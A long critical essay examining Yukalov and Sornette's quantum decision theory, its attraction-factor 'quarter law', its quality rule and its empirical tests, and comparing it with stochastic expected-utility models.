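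The quantum derivation restricts the choice probability p in a way that the bare sum f + q does not. The terms that add up to f cannot be negative, so f is zero only if every term is zero, and a density matrix allows no interference with a possibility whose probability is zero. An option with f = 0 must therefore also have q = 0, and nobody should choose it. More generally, with M emotions, p can be at most M times f. Yukalov's 2023 review lists five lotteries, in pairs that mix gains and losses, whose utility factor is 0.00, yet between 27% and 45% of people chose them. Even if those zeros are rounded, more than 50 emotions would have to interfere to produce a share of 27%.

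### The length of a noise vector

The example does not meet a condition that Yukalov states early in his derivation. Each noise vector must have unit length, so the squares of an option's coefficients must add up to 1, but for (1, 1) they add up to 2. However, this condition is incompatible with the rest of the derivation.

Shrinking both vectors to (1/√2, 1/√2), or about (0.71, 0.71), halves every probability, so p(A) and p(B) add up to only ½. Changing the density matrix so that every entry in both blocks is ¼ restores the total and gives each option a probability of ½. But the utility factors are then ¼ each and add up to ½ instead of 1, and both attraction factors are +¼, which breaks the alternation law.

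No other choice of density matrix helps. With vectors of unit length, p(n) cannot exceed the sum of the diagonal entries in option n's block, and over all the options those sums add up to 1. The probabilities can add up to 1 only if every option reaches its maximum. That happens only when ρ_n(μ,ν) = p(n) a_n(μ) a_n(ν), and substituting this into the formula for q gives

q(n) = p(n) [1 − Σ a_n(μ)⁴].

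If a set of squares adds up to 1, the squares of those squares add up to at most 1, so q(n) is never negative. The attraction factors must also add up to zero, so each of them is zero. Emotion therefore has no effect when the noise vectors have unit length.

The earlier papers avoid the problem. *Processing Information in Quantum Decision Theory* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2008) deliberately leaves the corresponding vectors without a fixed length, because two separate normalisation conditions could contradict each other. It requires only that the probabilities add up to 1. *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2011) does the same. The formula p = f + q therefore still holds if one drops the unit-length condition from the 2023 version.

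Dropping it causes a problem, because the standard theory of measurement relies on it. In quantum mechanics, a measurement repeated immediately gives the same result, and Yukalov expects the same of a person who has no time to think again. But with the vectors (1, 1), his formula for the state of mind after a choice gives the repeated choice a probability of 4 instead of 1. Yukalov and Sornette had accepted in 2008 that their operators lack the property that makes a repeated measurement give the same result. Their intuition was that marrying twice is not the same as marrying once, but this weakens the analogy with measurement.

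The meaning of the interfering possibilities has also changed. In 2011 Yukalov and Sornette illustrated interference with someone who is choosing a friend and has not yet decided whether to get rich by hard work or as a gangster. The two ways of getting rich were the interfering possibilities, and they named emotions as another source of interference. Yukalov and Sornette (2017), in *Quantum Probabilities as Behavioral Probabilities*, instead used a person's doubts, such as whether the problem contains a hidden trap. By 2023 the possibilities were joy, sadness, anger and fear. Since the algebra is much the same each time, it cannot be the basis for identifying q with emotion.

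### From a result to a postulate

Yukalov and Sornette wrote in 2017 that the form of the choice probability "is not an assumption" but follows from the quantum definition of probability, unlike in theories that add an extra term to expected utility by hand. *Quantification of emotions in decision making* (Yukalov, 2022) aims to keep the theory's main points without any quantum formulas, and it assumes this form instead. Its first axiom is that the choice probability p is the sum of a rational fraction f and an attraction factor, and its "correspondence principle" requires p to become f when emotions play no role. *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (Yukalov, 2023) describes the quantum version as the theory's first formulation and the classical one as an equivalent restatement.

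The classical version is simpler but loses the restriction on options with f = 0. It keeps the alternation law, under which the attraction factors add up to zero. The law doesn't require quantum mechanics, because the differences between any two sets of percentages that each total 100 add up to zero. For example, if three options have choice probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and utility factors of 40%, 40% and 20%, the attraction factors are +10, −10 and 0 percentage points. Yukalov and Sornette presented the law as a theorem in 2011 and used it to explain why people avoid uncertain actions, but no experiment could contradict it.

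The same is true of p = f + q as long as q is free, because q is then just p minus f. The formula predicts behaviour only once independent rules fix f and the size and sign of q. Yukalov and Yukalova gave three reasons in 2026 for adding the two parts, but without such rules these reasons matter only if reasoning and feeling actually combine by addition.

The first is that, according to the psychological literature, emotion and logic act additively. Suppose this is right. It still doesn't settle what they add up to. Feelings and reasons might add up in how much a person wants an option, in which case the total must still pass through some rule that turns wanting into probability. Under the logit rule, an option's weight is the exponential of its value, and

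exp(U + E) = exp(U) × exp(E),

where U is the rational value, E is the emotional pull, and both are in units of μ. An emotion that adds to the value therefore multiplies the weight. Adding at one level is multiplying at the next.

Their second reason is the disputed claim that emotion and reasoning take place in different parts of the brain. Even complete separation would not imply that probabilities add. Imagine two separate systems in the brain, one of which makes the decision on some occasions and the other on the rest. If the emotional system decides a share w of the time and then picks the option with probability g, the overall probability is

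p = (1 − w) f + w g.

Here q is w(g − f), so the effect of emotion shrinks as the rational probability approaches the emotional one.

The third reason is mathematical. Without emotion, the theory must reduce to rational choice, so p must tend to f as q tends to 0. A product f × q tends to 0 instead, so Yukalov and Yukalova reject multiplication and take addition as the simplest form left. But this excludes only a product in which "no emotion" is represented by zero. Multiplication has a different neutral number, which is 1. Give each option an emotional weight w(n) and let

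p(n) = f(n) w(n) / Σ f(m) w(m), summed over all options m.

When every weight tends to 1, p tends to f, as the condition requires. Yukalov and Yukalova use a formula of this kind a page later to obtain the utility factor. They multiply a trial probability by the exponential of βU, where β measures how much the person trusts the decision problem, and divide by the total. When β is zero, the exponential is 1 and the utility factor equals the trial probability.

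The three combination rules give the same result only when f is one half. The table shows the probability of choosing the attractive option out of two, using invented settings chosen so that each rule turns 50% into 75%.

| Utility factor of the attractive option | Add a quarter | Multiply its weight by 3 | Emotion decides half the time and always picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 25% | 55% |
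| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 95% | 88% | 85% |
| 90% | 115% | 96% | 95% |

In the last row, simple addition gives an impossible probability, and Yukalov handles such cases by capping the result at 100%. The other two rules always stay between 0 and 100%, but that doesn't prove either is right. Kahneman and Tversky's problems do little to distinguish the three rules, because the rational scores are mostly close to one half, where all three can be set to agree. Choices in which one option is clearly better on average would distinguish them.

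### Does a theory of choice need quantum mathematics?

Scientists have proposed quantum accounts of the mind since Niels Bohr. Some accounts hold that the brain is literally a quantum system, but the physicist Max Tegmark and others have argued that quantum states in the brain would decohere too quickly for neurons to use them. Other accounts use only the mathematics of quantum theory, and Yukalov and Sornette always placed their work in this group. In 2011 they stressed that a decision maker need not be a quantum object, and compared their method to differential equations, which mathematicians developed to describe the motion of planets and now use in many other fields.

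In 2023 Yukalov listed that comparison as the usual defence of quantum models, then gave the critics' replies. They call the analogies superficial and say that some quantum models contradict the data even qualitatively. They also object that the models contain many quantities nobody knows how to measure. For example, a quantum model of how a mind changes over time needs a Hamiltonian, which in physics represents the energy of a system, but it is unclear what it would represent in psychology. Yukalov adds that no purely quantum theory of decision has made a numerical prediction without relying on assumptions unrelated to quantum theory.

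Yukalov concludes in the review that the brain is a classical object, so its functioning must allow a classical description, and that choosing the quantum one is "merely a matter of fashion". He still defends the study of quantum measurement as a source of ideas, including the idea that a choice probability has two terms. Three years later, Yukalov and Yukalova called the assumption of quantum behaviour unjustified and complained that researchers fit parameters to the same experiments the parameters are supposed to explain. They also set aside the idea of interference between modes of intrinsic noise, from which Yukalov had derived f + q in 2023.

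The brain's being classical doesn't rule out a quantum formalism, since Yukalov himself grants that such a formalism can describe a classical system. The remaining question is which description is simpler. Yukalov now favors the classical one, but in 2017 he and Sornette argued that the quantum description is more practical, because a classical equivalent of a quantum system needs infinitely many hidden variables. His later view is more convincing for a formula with two terms, since someone who wants only p = f + q can write it down without a density matrix.

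Other researchers in the field want more from the formalism than a sum of two terms, and they usually place the interference between the options themselves. Yukalov objects that a shopper may wonder whether to buy an apple or a banana, but no one can ask the seller for a quantum superposition of the two. His 2011 paper with Sornette already contains a reply. It combines intended actions, before the choice, and a person can lean partly towards each of two options without having either.

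The most specific dispute concerns the order of questions. People often answer a pair of yes-or-no questions differently depending on which comes first. In basic classical probability, the chance of "yes to A and no to B" is the same in either order, while in quantum theory the first measurement changes the state and so affects the second. The quantum models also imply that the chance of giving different answers to the two questions is exactly the same in both orders. For example, suppose that when A comes first, 30% of people answer yes then no and 10% answer no then yes. When B comes first, the two mixed patterns may have different shares, such as 20% each, but they must still add up to 40%. Yukalov reports that many experiments have confirmed that the two totals match, and that some researchers conclude from this that the mind follows quantum rules.

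He answers that they have confused a sufficient condition with a necessary one. Quantum probabilities satisfy the equality, but so do others, including any classical probability that doesn't depend on order. Classical models of processes that unfold in time can also produce order effects, because the chance of moving from one answer to another need not be the same in both directions. His logic is right, and the equality doesn't prove that the mind is quantum. But his first example satisfies the equality only because it has no order effects, and the second can produce order effects but can also violate the equality. The quantum model produces both order effects and the equality without fitting anything, which is a reason to take it seriously as a description of this kind of data.

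Experiments contradict another prediction of the quantum model. If each answer corresponds to one direction in the space of mental states, then the chance of saying yes to B right after saying yes to A must equal the chance of saying yes to A right after saying yes to B. Defenders avoid this prediction by letting one answer correspond to several directions. Yukalov rejects that remedy because he thinks the several directions could always be relabeled as separate options. But he also shows that the model predicts equal chances with or without intrinsic noise. Treating emotion as noise therefore doesn't remove the prediction, and the experiments contradict his own quantum version too.

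## Putting numbers on utility and attraction

In 2022 Yukalov set out rules that turn p = f + q into predictions. One gives the utility factor f, another determines which option is more attractive, and a third sets the size of the attraction factor q. For any two lotteries, the rules predict, before anyone has chosen, what share of people will choose each one.

### The utility factor

The calculation starts from a trial probability f₀ for each option and adjusts it to take account of expected utility. Yukalov and Yukalova look for the probabilities f that minimise

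I = Σ f(n) ln[f(n)/f₀(n)] − β Σ f(n)U(n),

where the f(n) must add up to 1. The first sum is the Kullback–Leibler information, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and it grows as f moves away from f₀. The second sum rewards giving more probability to options with a higher expected utility U. At the minimum, ln[f(n)/f₀(n)] equals βU(n) plus a constant, so

f(n) = f₀(n) exp[βU(n)] / Σ f₀(m) exp[βU(m)].

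As β, the person's trust in the decision problem, grows, f approaches 1 for the best option and 0 for the others, as in ordinary utility maximisation. When β is zero, f equals f₀.

The trial probabilities come from the Luce rule, with each option's expected utility U as its weight. If expected utilities are negative, the weight is 1/|U|. Two options that lose 60 and 40 pounds on average therefore get probabilities of 40% and 60%.

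In *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory* (2018), Yukalov and Sornette justify this starting point by requiring that an option's f approach 1 as its expected utility becomes infinitely large, and 0 as its expected loss does. They reject equal trial probabilities, which would turn the formula into the logit rule, on the grounds that these limits would not hold. But the logit rule satisfies both limits whenever β is above zero, so the argument favours the Luce rule only when β is zero, the value used in all the tests below.

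When one expected utility is positive and the other negative, the rule's result depends on the unit. If two options are worth +10 and −10 pounds on average, their weights are 10 and 1/10, so the better option gets 99%. If someone counts in tens of pounds instead, both weights are 1 and each option gets 50%. The choice of unit makes no difference only when both signs are the same, but Yukalov and Sornette state that it never does. Yukalov suggests adding some minimal wealth to both options to make them positive, but the theory doesn't fix the amount. With 10 pounds added, the better option gets 100%, and with 100 pounds added it gets 55%.

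### The sign of the attraction factor

To decide which of two lotteries people find more attractive, Yukalov calculates a number for each one that he calls its quality:

Q = Σ u(x) × 30^p(x),

summed over the payments x, where p(x) is the probability of x. The lottery with the higher quality has a positive attraction factor and the other has a negative one. If the qualities are equal, the more attractive lottery is the one with more separate gains, or with fewer separate losses.

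In this formula, a gamble's attractiveness is proportional to the payments but grows exponentially with their probabilities. Yukalov bases this on a 2012 experiment by Kim, Seligman and Kable, from which he concludes that people choosing between gambles attend mainly to the probabilities. Even if they do, that doesn't imply exponential growth.

The number 30 comes from a thought experiment. One lottery pays u with probability p, and another pays λ times as much with a probability λ times smaller, so their expected utilities are equal. With an unknown base b, their qualities are equal when

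u b^p = λu b^(p/λ), which gives b = λ^(λ/[(λ − 1)p]).

Yukalov assumes that people prefer the likelier payment when λ is small, and that the larger payment becomes more attractive at about λ = 10. For the likelier payment he takes p = 0.75, the midpoint between an even chance and certainty. This gives b = 10^1.48, or about 30.

Other round numbers would have served as well, and they give different bases. With p = 0.6 the base is 71, and with p = 0.9 it is 17. If people switched at a fivefold payment, the base would be 15, and at a twentyfold payment it would be 67. Yukalov and Sornette had used a base of 10 in 2018, motivated by the decimal number system. Bases of 10 and 30 can rank the same options differently. A base of 10 makes a 10% chance of 100 pounds more attractive than 10 pounds for certain (126 against 100), whereas a base of 30 makes the certain sum more attractive (300 against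 141).

The quality formula also works much like prospect theory's decision weights. Dividing by 30 gives a certain payment a weight of 1, an even chance a weight of 0.18, and a one-in-a-thousand chance a weight of 0.033, which is 33 times its probability. Yukalov and Yukalova object to theories that replace expected utility with specially designed functionals. Q is such a functional, although their theory uses it only to find a sign. Q depends on how a lottery is described. An even chance of 100 pounds has a quality of 548, but the same lottery described as two separate 25% chances of 100 pounds has a quality of 468.

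### The quarter law

Yukalov derives the size of q from an assumption of ignorance. Since the choice probability must lie between 0 and 1, q must lie between −f and 1 − f. An attractive option's q is therefore somewhere between 0 and 1 − f. Yukalov estimates it by the midpoint, (1 − f)/2. The utility factor can be anything from 0 to 1, so he replaces it by its own midpoint, ½, and obtains

q = (1 − ½)/2 = ¼.

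For the unattractive option, the midpoint between −f and 0 is −f/2, which becomes −¼. This is the quarter law, which predicts p = f ± 0.25, cut off at 0 and 1.

The second averaging step is hard to justify, because anyone who applies the theory to a particular choice has already calculated f. Without that step, the attractive option has

p = f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2,

which is the rule for a person whose emotions decide half the time and always pick the attractive option.

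An older derivation appears in Favre, Wittwer and colleagues (2016), *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices*. They suppose that q is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, which gives it a probability density of ½. The integral of ½q from 0 to 1 is ¼, and they take this as the average attraction factor of the attractive option. But the integral covers only the half of cases in which q is positive, so the average of q among those cases is ¼ divided by ½, which is ½. They point out that several other distributions also give ¼, but the same correction changes each of those results to ½.

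Ignorance can also mean that f and p are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, in which case the average distance between them is ⅓. Three ways of assuming ignorance therefore give ¼, ⅓ and ½. The theory gives no reason to prefer one of them, so only data can support ¼.

When there are more than two options, Yukalov ranks them by attractiveness, assumes equal gaps between neighbours, and keeps the average size of the attraction factor q at ¼. With three options and a gap of Δ, the attraction factors are Δ, 0 and −Δ. Their average size is 2Δ/3, so Δ must be ⅜. With four options, the same reasoning gives ⅜, ⅛, −⅛ and −⅜.

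These values can produce negative probabilities. Four equally useful options each have f = ¼, so the predicted probabilities are 62.5%, 37.5%, 12.5% and −12.5%. Replacing the negative one with zero brings the total to 112.5%. The 2022 and 2026 papers test the law only on choices between two options.

### The Allais pair

With utility proportional to money and payments in thousands of pounds, the rules give these results for the two problems from Kahneman and Tversky that contradict expected utility theory.

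| Choice | Option | Utility factor | Quality | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty on offer | 2,500 at 33%, 2,400 at 66%, nothing at 1% | 0.501 | 30.3 | 25% | 18% |
| Certainty on offer | 2,400 for certain | 0.499 | 72.0 | 75% | 82% |
| No certainty on offer | 2,500 at 33%, otherwise nothing | 0.503 | 7.68 | 75% | 83% |
| No certainty on offer | 2,400 at 34%, otherwise nothing | 0.497 | 7.63 | 25% | 17% |

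Both predictions are within eight percentage points of the data. The sign flips between the two choices because certainty multiplies a payment by 30, while chances of 33% and 34% multiply it by almost the same number (3.07 and 3.18), so the larger payment is preferred.

The 2,500 option wins by less than 1%, with a quality of 7.68 against 7.63, yet this gap produces the same attraction factor of ±0.25 as the gap between 72 and 30.3. If the 34% chance became 35%, that option's quality would rise to 7.89 and the predicted share choosing the 2,500 would drop from 75% to about 25%. It is hard to believe that one percentage point would change the choice of half the population. The attraction factor also has the right sign only if the base is below about 59.

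Yukalov and Yukalova apply the same rules to Allais's own version of the paradox. People choose between a certain million and a gamble that pays one million at 89%, five million at 10% and nothing at 1%. The certain million has a utility factor of 0.418 and a quality of 30, compared with 0.582 and 27.7 for the gamble. The certain million should therefore attract 67% of people, and the majority does choose it. This prediction requires a base above about 23. With the 2018 base of 10, the gamble would be the more attractive option, and only 17% should choose the certain million.

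When both options are uncertain, a 10% chance of five million is both more useful (0.82) and more attractive than an 11% chance of one million. Adding its attraction to its utility gives 1.07, which the cut-off reduces to 1, so the model predicts that nobody will choose the other ticket. Yukalov and Yukalova say only that the five-million ticket is certainly preferable.

Yukalov describes his predictions for Kahneman and Tversky's problems as "involving no fitting parameters". This is literally true, since nobody tuned the base of 30 by computer to match the answers, but he settled on the 75% and the factor of ten more than forty years after they published those answers. The 2018 paper had also claimed to need no fitting parameters, but its base fails on Allais's problem. Together the two Allais problems allow any base from about 23 to 59, and several of the equally natural assumptions above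 lead outside that range. A stricter test would fix the base, β and the utility function first and then predict the signs in a new experiment.

### Eighteen problems from Kahneman and Tversky

Yukalov applies the recipe to 18 of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, ten with gains and eight with losses. About 100 people answered each problem. The recipe gets the sign of the attraction factor right in all 18. On average, 77% of people chose the more popular option, compared with a predicted 75%, and the average attraction factor was 0.27.

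Here the sign rule predicts all 18 signs correctly with any base from 5 to 59, although it needs the tie-breaking rule in two problems where the qualities are equal. Seven of the problems with losses are mirror images of problems with gains, so the 18 problems are not separate tests. Quality changes sign when gains become losses, so the rule reverses its prediction, and people mostly reversed their choices too.

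The size of the attraction factor is a weaker result than it looks. In 12 of the 18 problems the two options have the same expected value, and in the other six f is between 0.48 and 0.52. The quarter law therefore amounts to the claim that about three-quarters of people choose the favourite, and 75% is simply the midpoint of the possible range for a majority, 50% to 100%. Kahneman and Tversky also selected these problems to demonstrate clear preferences, so the average majority of 77% may reflect their selection as much as emotion.

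The law's individual predictions are off by about nine percentage points on average, and sometimes by much more. In two choices between losses, it predicted majorities of similar size, but the actual majorities were very different. When people chose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% took the gamble, against a prediction of 73%. When they chose between a 25% chance of losing 3,000 and a 20% chance of losing 4,000, 58% preferred the smaller loss, against a prediction of 77%.

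Yukalov also writes that people preferred the lottery with the higher utility in only two of the 18 problems, and presents this as a failure of expected utility theory. But in 12 of those problems the expected values are equal, so there is no higher one to prefer. By his figures, the majority chose the lottery with the higher expected value in three of the other six.

### Seventeen points out of a hundred, or twenty-two

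The larger test uses the experiment in which 142 people chose between 91 pairs of lotteries in two sessions. Yukalov lists 67 of these pairs, 27 with gains, 19 with losses and 21 that mix the two, and finds an average attraction factor of 0.22 in each group. He includes only pairs in which the share of people choosing an option differed from its utility factor by more than 0.1 in at least one session, so this filter apparently excluded the other 24. In 2026 Yukalov and Yukalova cite the 67 pairs as evidence for the law without mentioning the filter.

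Yukalov uses the filter because random variation produces differences of about 0.1, so he treats smaller differences as noise and sets q to zero. This is sensible for testing a single pair. With 142 people, chance alone typically shifts a share by about four percentage points, so a gap of less than ten could easily be an accident. But leaving out the small gaps makes the average too large. If the attraction factors of the 24 omitted pairs lie between 0 and 0.1, the average over all 91 pairs is between 0.16 and 0.19.

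The filter also makes the law hard to contradict. Among the gains-only pairs, the more popular option had an average utility factor of 0.58, so its attraction factor could average at most 0.42. Since the filter removes pairs with an attraction factor below 0.1, the average had to fall roughly between 0.1 and 0.42, and one quarter is near the middle of that range.

Yukalov's procedure treats noise and emotion as opposites and tells them apart by size, which fits poorly with a theory that describes emotion as the intrinsic noise of the decision. The gaps he assigns to emotion are also very steady. The average share choosing the more popular of two gains was 80% in each of two sessions held two weeks apart, as one would expect of a systematic preference.

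The paper reports no qualities for these pairs and seems to infer the signs of q from the choices, so this test concerns only the size of q. In 56 of the 67 pairs, the majority chose the option with the higher utility factor. In one pair with only gains, the better option had a utility factor of 0.66, and 96% of people chose it in the first session. Yukalov records the difference of 0.30 as the attraction factor q, but a simpler explanation is that nearly everyone noticed which option was better.

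The Luce ratio cannot capture this because it barely changes in response to differences that people find obvious. A higher β would make f respond more strongly, and with f at 0.96 there would be nothing left to attribute to emotion. The size of the attraction factor therefore depends on setting β to zero. For most of these pairs, q measures how much more decisive people are than the Luce ratio predicts, usually in favor of the option with the higher expected value.

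### Two hundred choices each

Favre and colleagues, including Yukalov and Sornette, tested the law on 27 people, 13 women and 14 men with an average age of about 26. Each made 200 choices, for a total of 5,400. In every question, they chose between a chance of winning 50 Swiss francs and a smaller amount for certain. The chance ranged from 5% to 90% and the certain amount from 0 to 49 francs. Participants knew they would be paid the outcome of one randomly chosen question.

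The utility factor of the gamble is f = 50p/(50p + x), where p is the chance of winning and x the certain amount. Few questions came up often enough to give a reliable percentage, so the researchers grouped those with the same utility factor to two decimal places. At f = 0.5, where the gamble and the certain sum are worth the same on average, they had 224 choices. Only about 21% of these were for the gamble, so its attraction factor was −0.29. An older rule for the sign of the attraction factor, which compares the largest payments and the chances of the worst outcomes, had predicted that the certain sum would be more attractive.

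This result is the strongest evidence for the law, because the researchers did not select the questions for their lopsided answers. But emotion isn't needed to explain it. A person whose utility for money is its square root would always take the certain sum in these questions, and some ordinary risk aversion in most people would produce the same figure.

The law does worse over the whole range of utility factors. The average size of q was 0.17 when the researchers pooled everyone's choices and 0.21 when they calculated an average for each person first. They consider both figures consistent with 0.25 because the difference is less than two standard deviations. But the standard deviation measures how widely single values scatter, while the uncertainty of an average is its standard error. The standard error was 0.01 in both cases, so the averages fall short of 0.25 by eight and four standard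 errors.

Favre and colleagues acknowledge that the standard error does not account for the gap. They attribute it to their sample of young, educated people from a rich country, about whom the assumption of no prior information does not hold, and they doubt that more participants of the same kind would close it. This defence makes the law difficult to refute, since any real group has characteristics that could be used to explain a gap. Favre and colleagues also had to leave out the groups of questions in which everybody made the same choice, because the cut-off at 0 and 1 hides the true value of q there.

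The sign of q changes within this data. Around f = 0.5, people took the gamble much less often than would be expected from its utility factor. As the gamble improved, they switched to it quickly, men at utility factors between 0.50 and 0.55 and women between 0.55 and 0.66. The choices therefore follow an S-shaped curve, whereas the quarter law gives two straight lines, one a quarter above f and one a quarter below it. Favre and colleagues suggest that a better utility factor might turn the prediction into a logistic curve.

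The later quality rule does not fix this. One of their example questions offers a choice between a 40% chance of 50 francs and 10 francs for certain. The gamble's utility factor is 0.67, but its quality is 195 against 300 for the certain sum, so the rule predicts that only 42% of people will take it. By that question, both the men and the women, as groups, had already switched to the gamble. Yukalov offered the quality rule for lotteries with close utilities, which would exclude this question. But he and Yukalova also use it on Allais's problem, where the utility factors are 0.418 and 0.582, and neither paper specifies how close the utilities must be.

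The law also fits few individuals. Favre and colleagues show the choices of four participants. One almost always took the option with the higher average payment, as if calculating it each time. Another chose the certain sum unless the gamble was far better. A third seems to have made many choices at random. Only the fourth, who switched gradually, comes near the predicted pattern. The average therefore mixes quite different strategies, and the researchers suggest that sorting people by strategy would be more informative.

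### Emotions that fade in conversation

So far each person has decided alone. In the model that Yukalov and Yukalova published in September 2026, people learn what others have chosen and decide again. Each group j has its own utility factor and attraction factor. With two groups, i and j, the probability that a member of group j chooses a given option at the next step is

p_j(t + 1) = (1 − ε)[f_j + q_j(t)] + ε[f_i + q_i(t)].

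The number ε, between 0 and 1, measures the tendency to imitate. When it is zero, people rely on their own evaluation, and when it is 1 they copy the other group's. The utility factors stay fixed, while the attraction factors fade:

q_j(t) = q_j(0) exp[−M_j(t)].

M_j(t) stands for the information that group j has gathered and still remembers. At each step, what it learns from group i is

μ = p_j ln(p_j/p_i) + (1 − p_j) ln[(1 − p_j)/(1 − p_i)],

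the Kullback–Leibler information again, now as a measure of how much the two groups disagree. A group with long-term memory adds up the μ of every step, and a group with short-term memory keeps only the latest one.

The simulation begins with Allais's choice between the certain million and the gamble, where the certain million has f = 0.418. The long-memory group starts with an attraction factor of 0.25. Suppose that the short-memory group dislikes the certain million and starts at −0.3. At first 67% of the long-memory group and 12% of the short-memory group choose it. Their disagreement is large (μ is 0.83 for the long-memory group and 0.66 for the short-memory group), so after one exchange the shares are 53% and 26%. The groups now disagree less, and the short-memory group remembers only this smaller disagreement, so its share drops back to 16%, close to where it finally settles. The long-memory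 group keeps adding each new disagreement to the earlier ones, and its share ends at 42%, with no attraction factor left.

The table shows the results without imitation for several starting points of the short-memory group. The long-memory group always starts at 0.25.

| Short-memory group starts at | Long-memory group ends at | Short-memory group ends at |
|---|---|---|
| −0.42 | 0 | −0.32 |
| −0.30 | 0 | −0.26 |
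| −0.10 | 0 | −0.098 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.26 | 0 | 0.23 |

Yukalov and Yukalova emphasise that exchanging information reduces the influence of emotion, but the form of their model rules out an increase. Kullback–Leibler information is never negative, so M is never negative and the exponential never exceeds 1. A conversation can therefore shrink an attraction factor or leave it unchanged, but the model cannot represent people talking each other into a panic.

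Only disagreement weakens emotion in the model. If both groups start at 0.25, μ is zero and 67% of each group keeps choosing the certain million forever, however much they talk. In the row that starts at 0.10, the long-memory group's emotion fades until it matches the other group's, then stops fading because the groups no longer disagree.

Yukalov and Yukalova say that the exchange eliminates the Allais paradox for people with long memories. But even when q is zero, 42% of them take the certain million, because the utility factor spreads choices over both options. The simulation also covers only one of the two choices that make up the paradox.

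*Discrete Versus Continuous Algorithms in Dynamics of Affective Decision Making* (Yukalov and Yukalova, 2023) had already compared a stepwise version of these equations with a continuous-time one. The two sometimes agree, but in one case with full imitation, the stepwise version ends with 50% of one group and 100% of the other choosing an option, while the continuous version ends with 80% of both. In other cases the continuous version settles down while the stepwise one fluctuates chaotically. Yukalov and Yukalova prefer the stepwise version because people receive information, process it and then decide. Their 2026 model is also unstable in some cases. With full imitation and a very strong initial attraction in the short-memory group, the long-memory group's choices oscillate permanently.

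Neither paper compares these simulations with observations. In 2026 Yukalov and Yukalova cited eleven earlier experiments as confirmation that emotional influence weakens when people decide repeatedly and exchange information. The experiments covered topics such as groups that decide better than individuals, repeated choices under uncertainty and errors in judging probability. They could support the general tendency, which the 2023 paper treats as an empirical fact and builds into the equation for q, but they do not test the exponential form, the use of Kullback–Leibler information or the division into long and short memories. Repetition alone is not enough to produce the tendency, since it brought participants in the experiment by Spicer and his colleagues no closer to expected value.

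## Do models with a noise term predict choices better?

Whether a noise term improves prediction depends on the model used for comparison. A model with noise almost automatically predicts better than a deterministic one, in which people always take the option with the higher expected utility. It can also be compared with expected utility plus ordinary error, or with prospect theory plus error. Compared with that last model, the attraction factor has so far added about one correct prediction per hundred.

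The answer also depends on how researchers score the predictions, and they mostly use two measures. The hit rate is the share of choices in which the person took the option the model rates as more likely. The likelihood is the probability the model gives to all of the person's choices together. Researchers report its logarithm, and values closer to zero are better.

Suppose someone answers ten questions and takes the option with the higher expected utility in eight of them. The deterministic model has a hit rate of 80%, but its likelihood is zero because it rules out the other two choices. Adding a 20% chance of choosing the other option by mistake leaves the hit rate at 80% and raises the log-likelihood from minus infinity to −5.0. A model that gives each option a 50% chance has a log-likelihood of −6.9.

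A model with a noise term has a higher likelihood than its deterministic version as soon as a person makes one choice that the deterministic version rules out. Noise that is equally likely to go either way doesn't change how many choices the model predicts correctly, because only a systematic shift can change which option the model favours.

### Expected utility with errors

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people 100 questions, each a choice between two lotteries, and repeated the questions on a second occasion. They fitted expected utility theory and several more general theories to the answers, with a normally distributed error in the comparison. A more general theory always fits at least as well as the one it generalises, so they used tests that penalise extra parameters. For many people, these tests did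 not show that several of the generalisations were better than expected utility theory. People changed about a quarter of their answers the second time, and Hey and Orme suggested that economists might do better to think about the noise than to devise more alternatives to expected utility.

In Blavatskyy's (2007) *Stochastic expected utility theory*, people maximise expected utility but make lopsided errors, because no error can push a lottery's value above its best prize or below its worst.

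This restriction alone produces a pattern that Tversky and Kahneman explained with decision weights. A small chance of a large prize has an expected utility near the bottom of its range, which leaves far more room to overvalue it than to undervalue it, so errors make people keener on it. A lottery that will probably pay its top prize is near the top of its range, so errors make people warier of it. A small chance of a large loss is also near the top of its range, so errors encourage people to buy insurance.

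Such errors also push choices towards the certain sum, as the Allais pattern requires, but the theory has trouble explaining how strong this effect is. The difference in expected utility between the two options is the same in both of Kahneman and Tversky's choices. If it is large enough for 83% of people to choose the riskier lottery in one, it also favours the gamble in the other, where only 18% took it.

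Blavatskyy reanalysed the data of ten well-known experiments and found that his theory fitted them at least as well as cumulative prospect theory did. It also fitted them as well as rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. Rank-dependent utility weights probabilities much as cumulative prospect theory does, but it values a person's total wealth instead of gains and losses. The errors in Blavatskyy's theory scatter the answers and also, on average, shift the value of a given lottery in one direction. This shift has the effect that the other two theories produce with probability weights.

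A theory's rank can also depend on the kind of noise that researchers add to it. Suppose that one person answers ten questions and researchers compare two invented theories. Theory X puts the difference in utility between the options at 1 in every question, and it predicts two answers wrongly. Theory Y predicts three answers wrongly, but it puts the difference at only 0.2 in those questions and at 3 in the other seven. The table gives the log-likelihoods when each theory has its best-fitting noise level.

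| Theory | Hits out of ten | With a tremble | With the logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Y | 7 | −6.1 | −2.6 |

X fits better than Y under the tremble rule, which penalizes every wrong prediction equally, because X makes fewer of them. The logit rule penalizes a wrong prediction only slightly when the options are nearly tied, and Y fits much better under that rule.

In *Models of Stochastic Choice and Decision Theories*, Blavatskyy and Pogrebna (2010) combined seven theories of choice with five models of noise, including the tremble, Fechner and random utility models, and fitted them to real data. The ranking of the theories and the estimates of their parameters depended on the noise model. All seven theories fitted significantly better with random utility, or with truncated errors whose size varied from one choice to another. These results support Loomes and Sugden's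 1995 warning that a theory's noise is no "optional add-on". If prospect theory fits better than expected utility, that result applies to the combinations of theory and noise that were compared, not to the theories alone.

### A formula for the attraction factor

The quarter law gives the attraction factor the same size in every choice. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, Kovalenko and her colleagues replaced it with a formula that they could fit to data:

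q(A) = min(f(A), f(B)) × tanh(a[U(A) − U(B)]), with q(B) = −q(A).

In the quantum theory, if two possibilities interfere within each option, the attraction factor cannot be larger in size than the option's utility factor. The two attraction factors are equal and opposite, so neither can exceed the smaller utility factor in size. This keeps every choice probability between 0 and 1 without a cut-off. The quarter law exceeds this limit whenever one utility factor is below a quarter.

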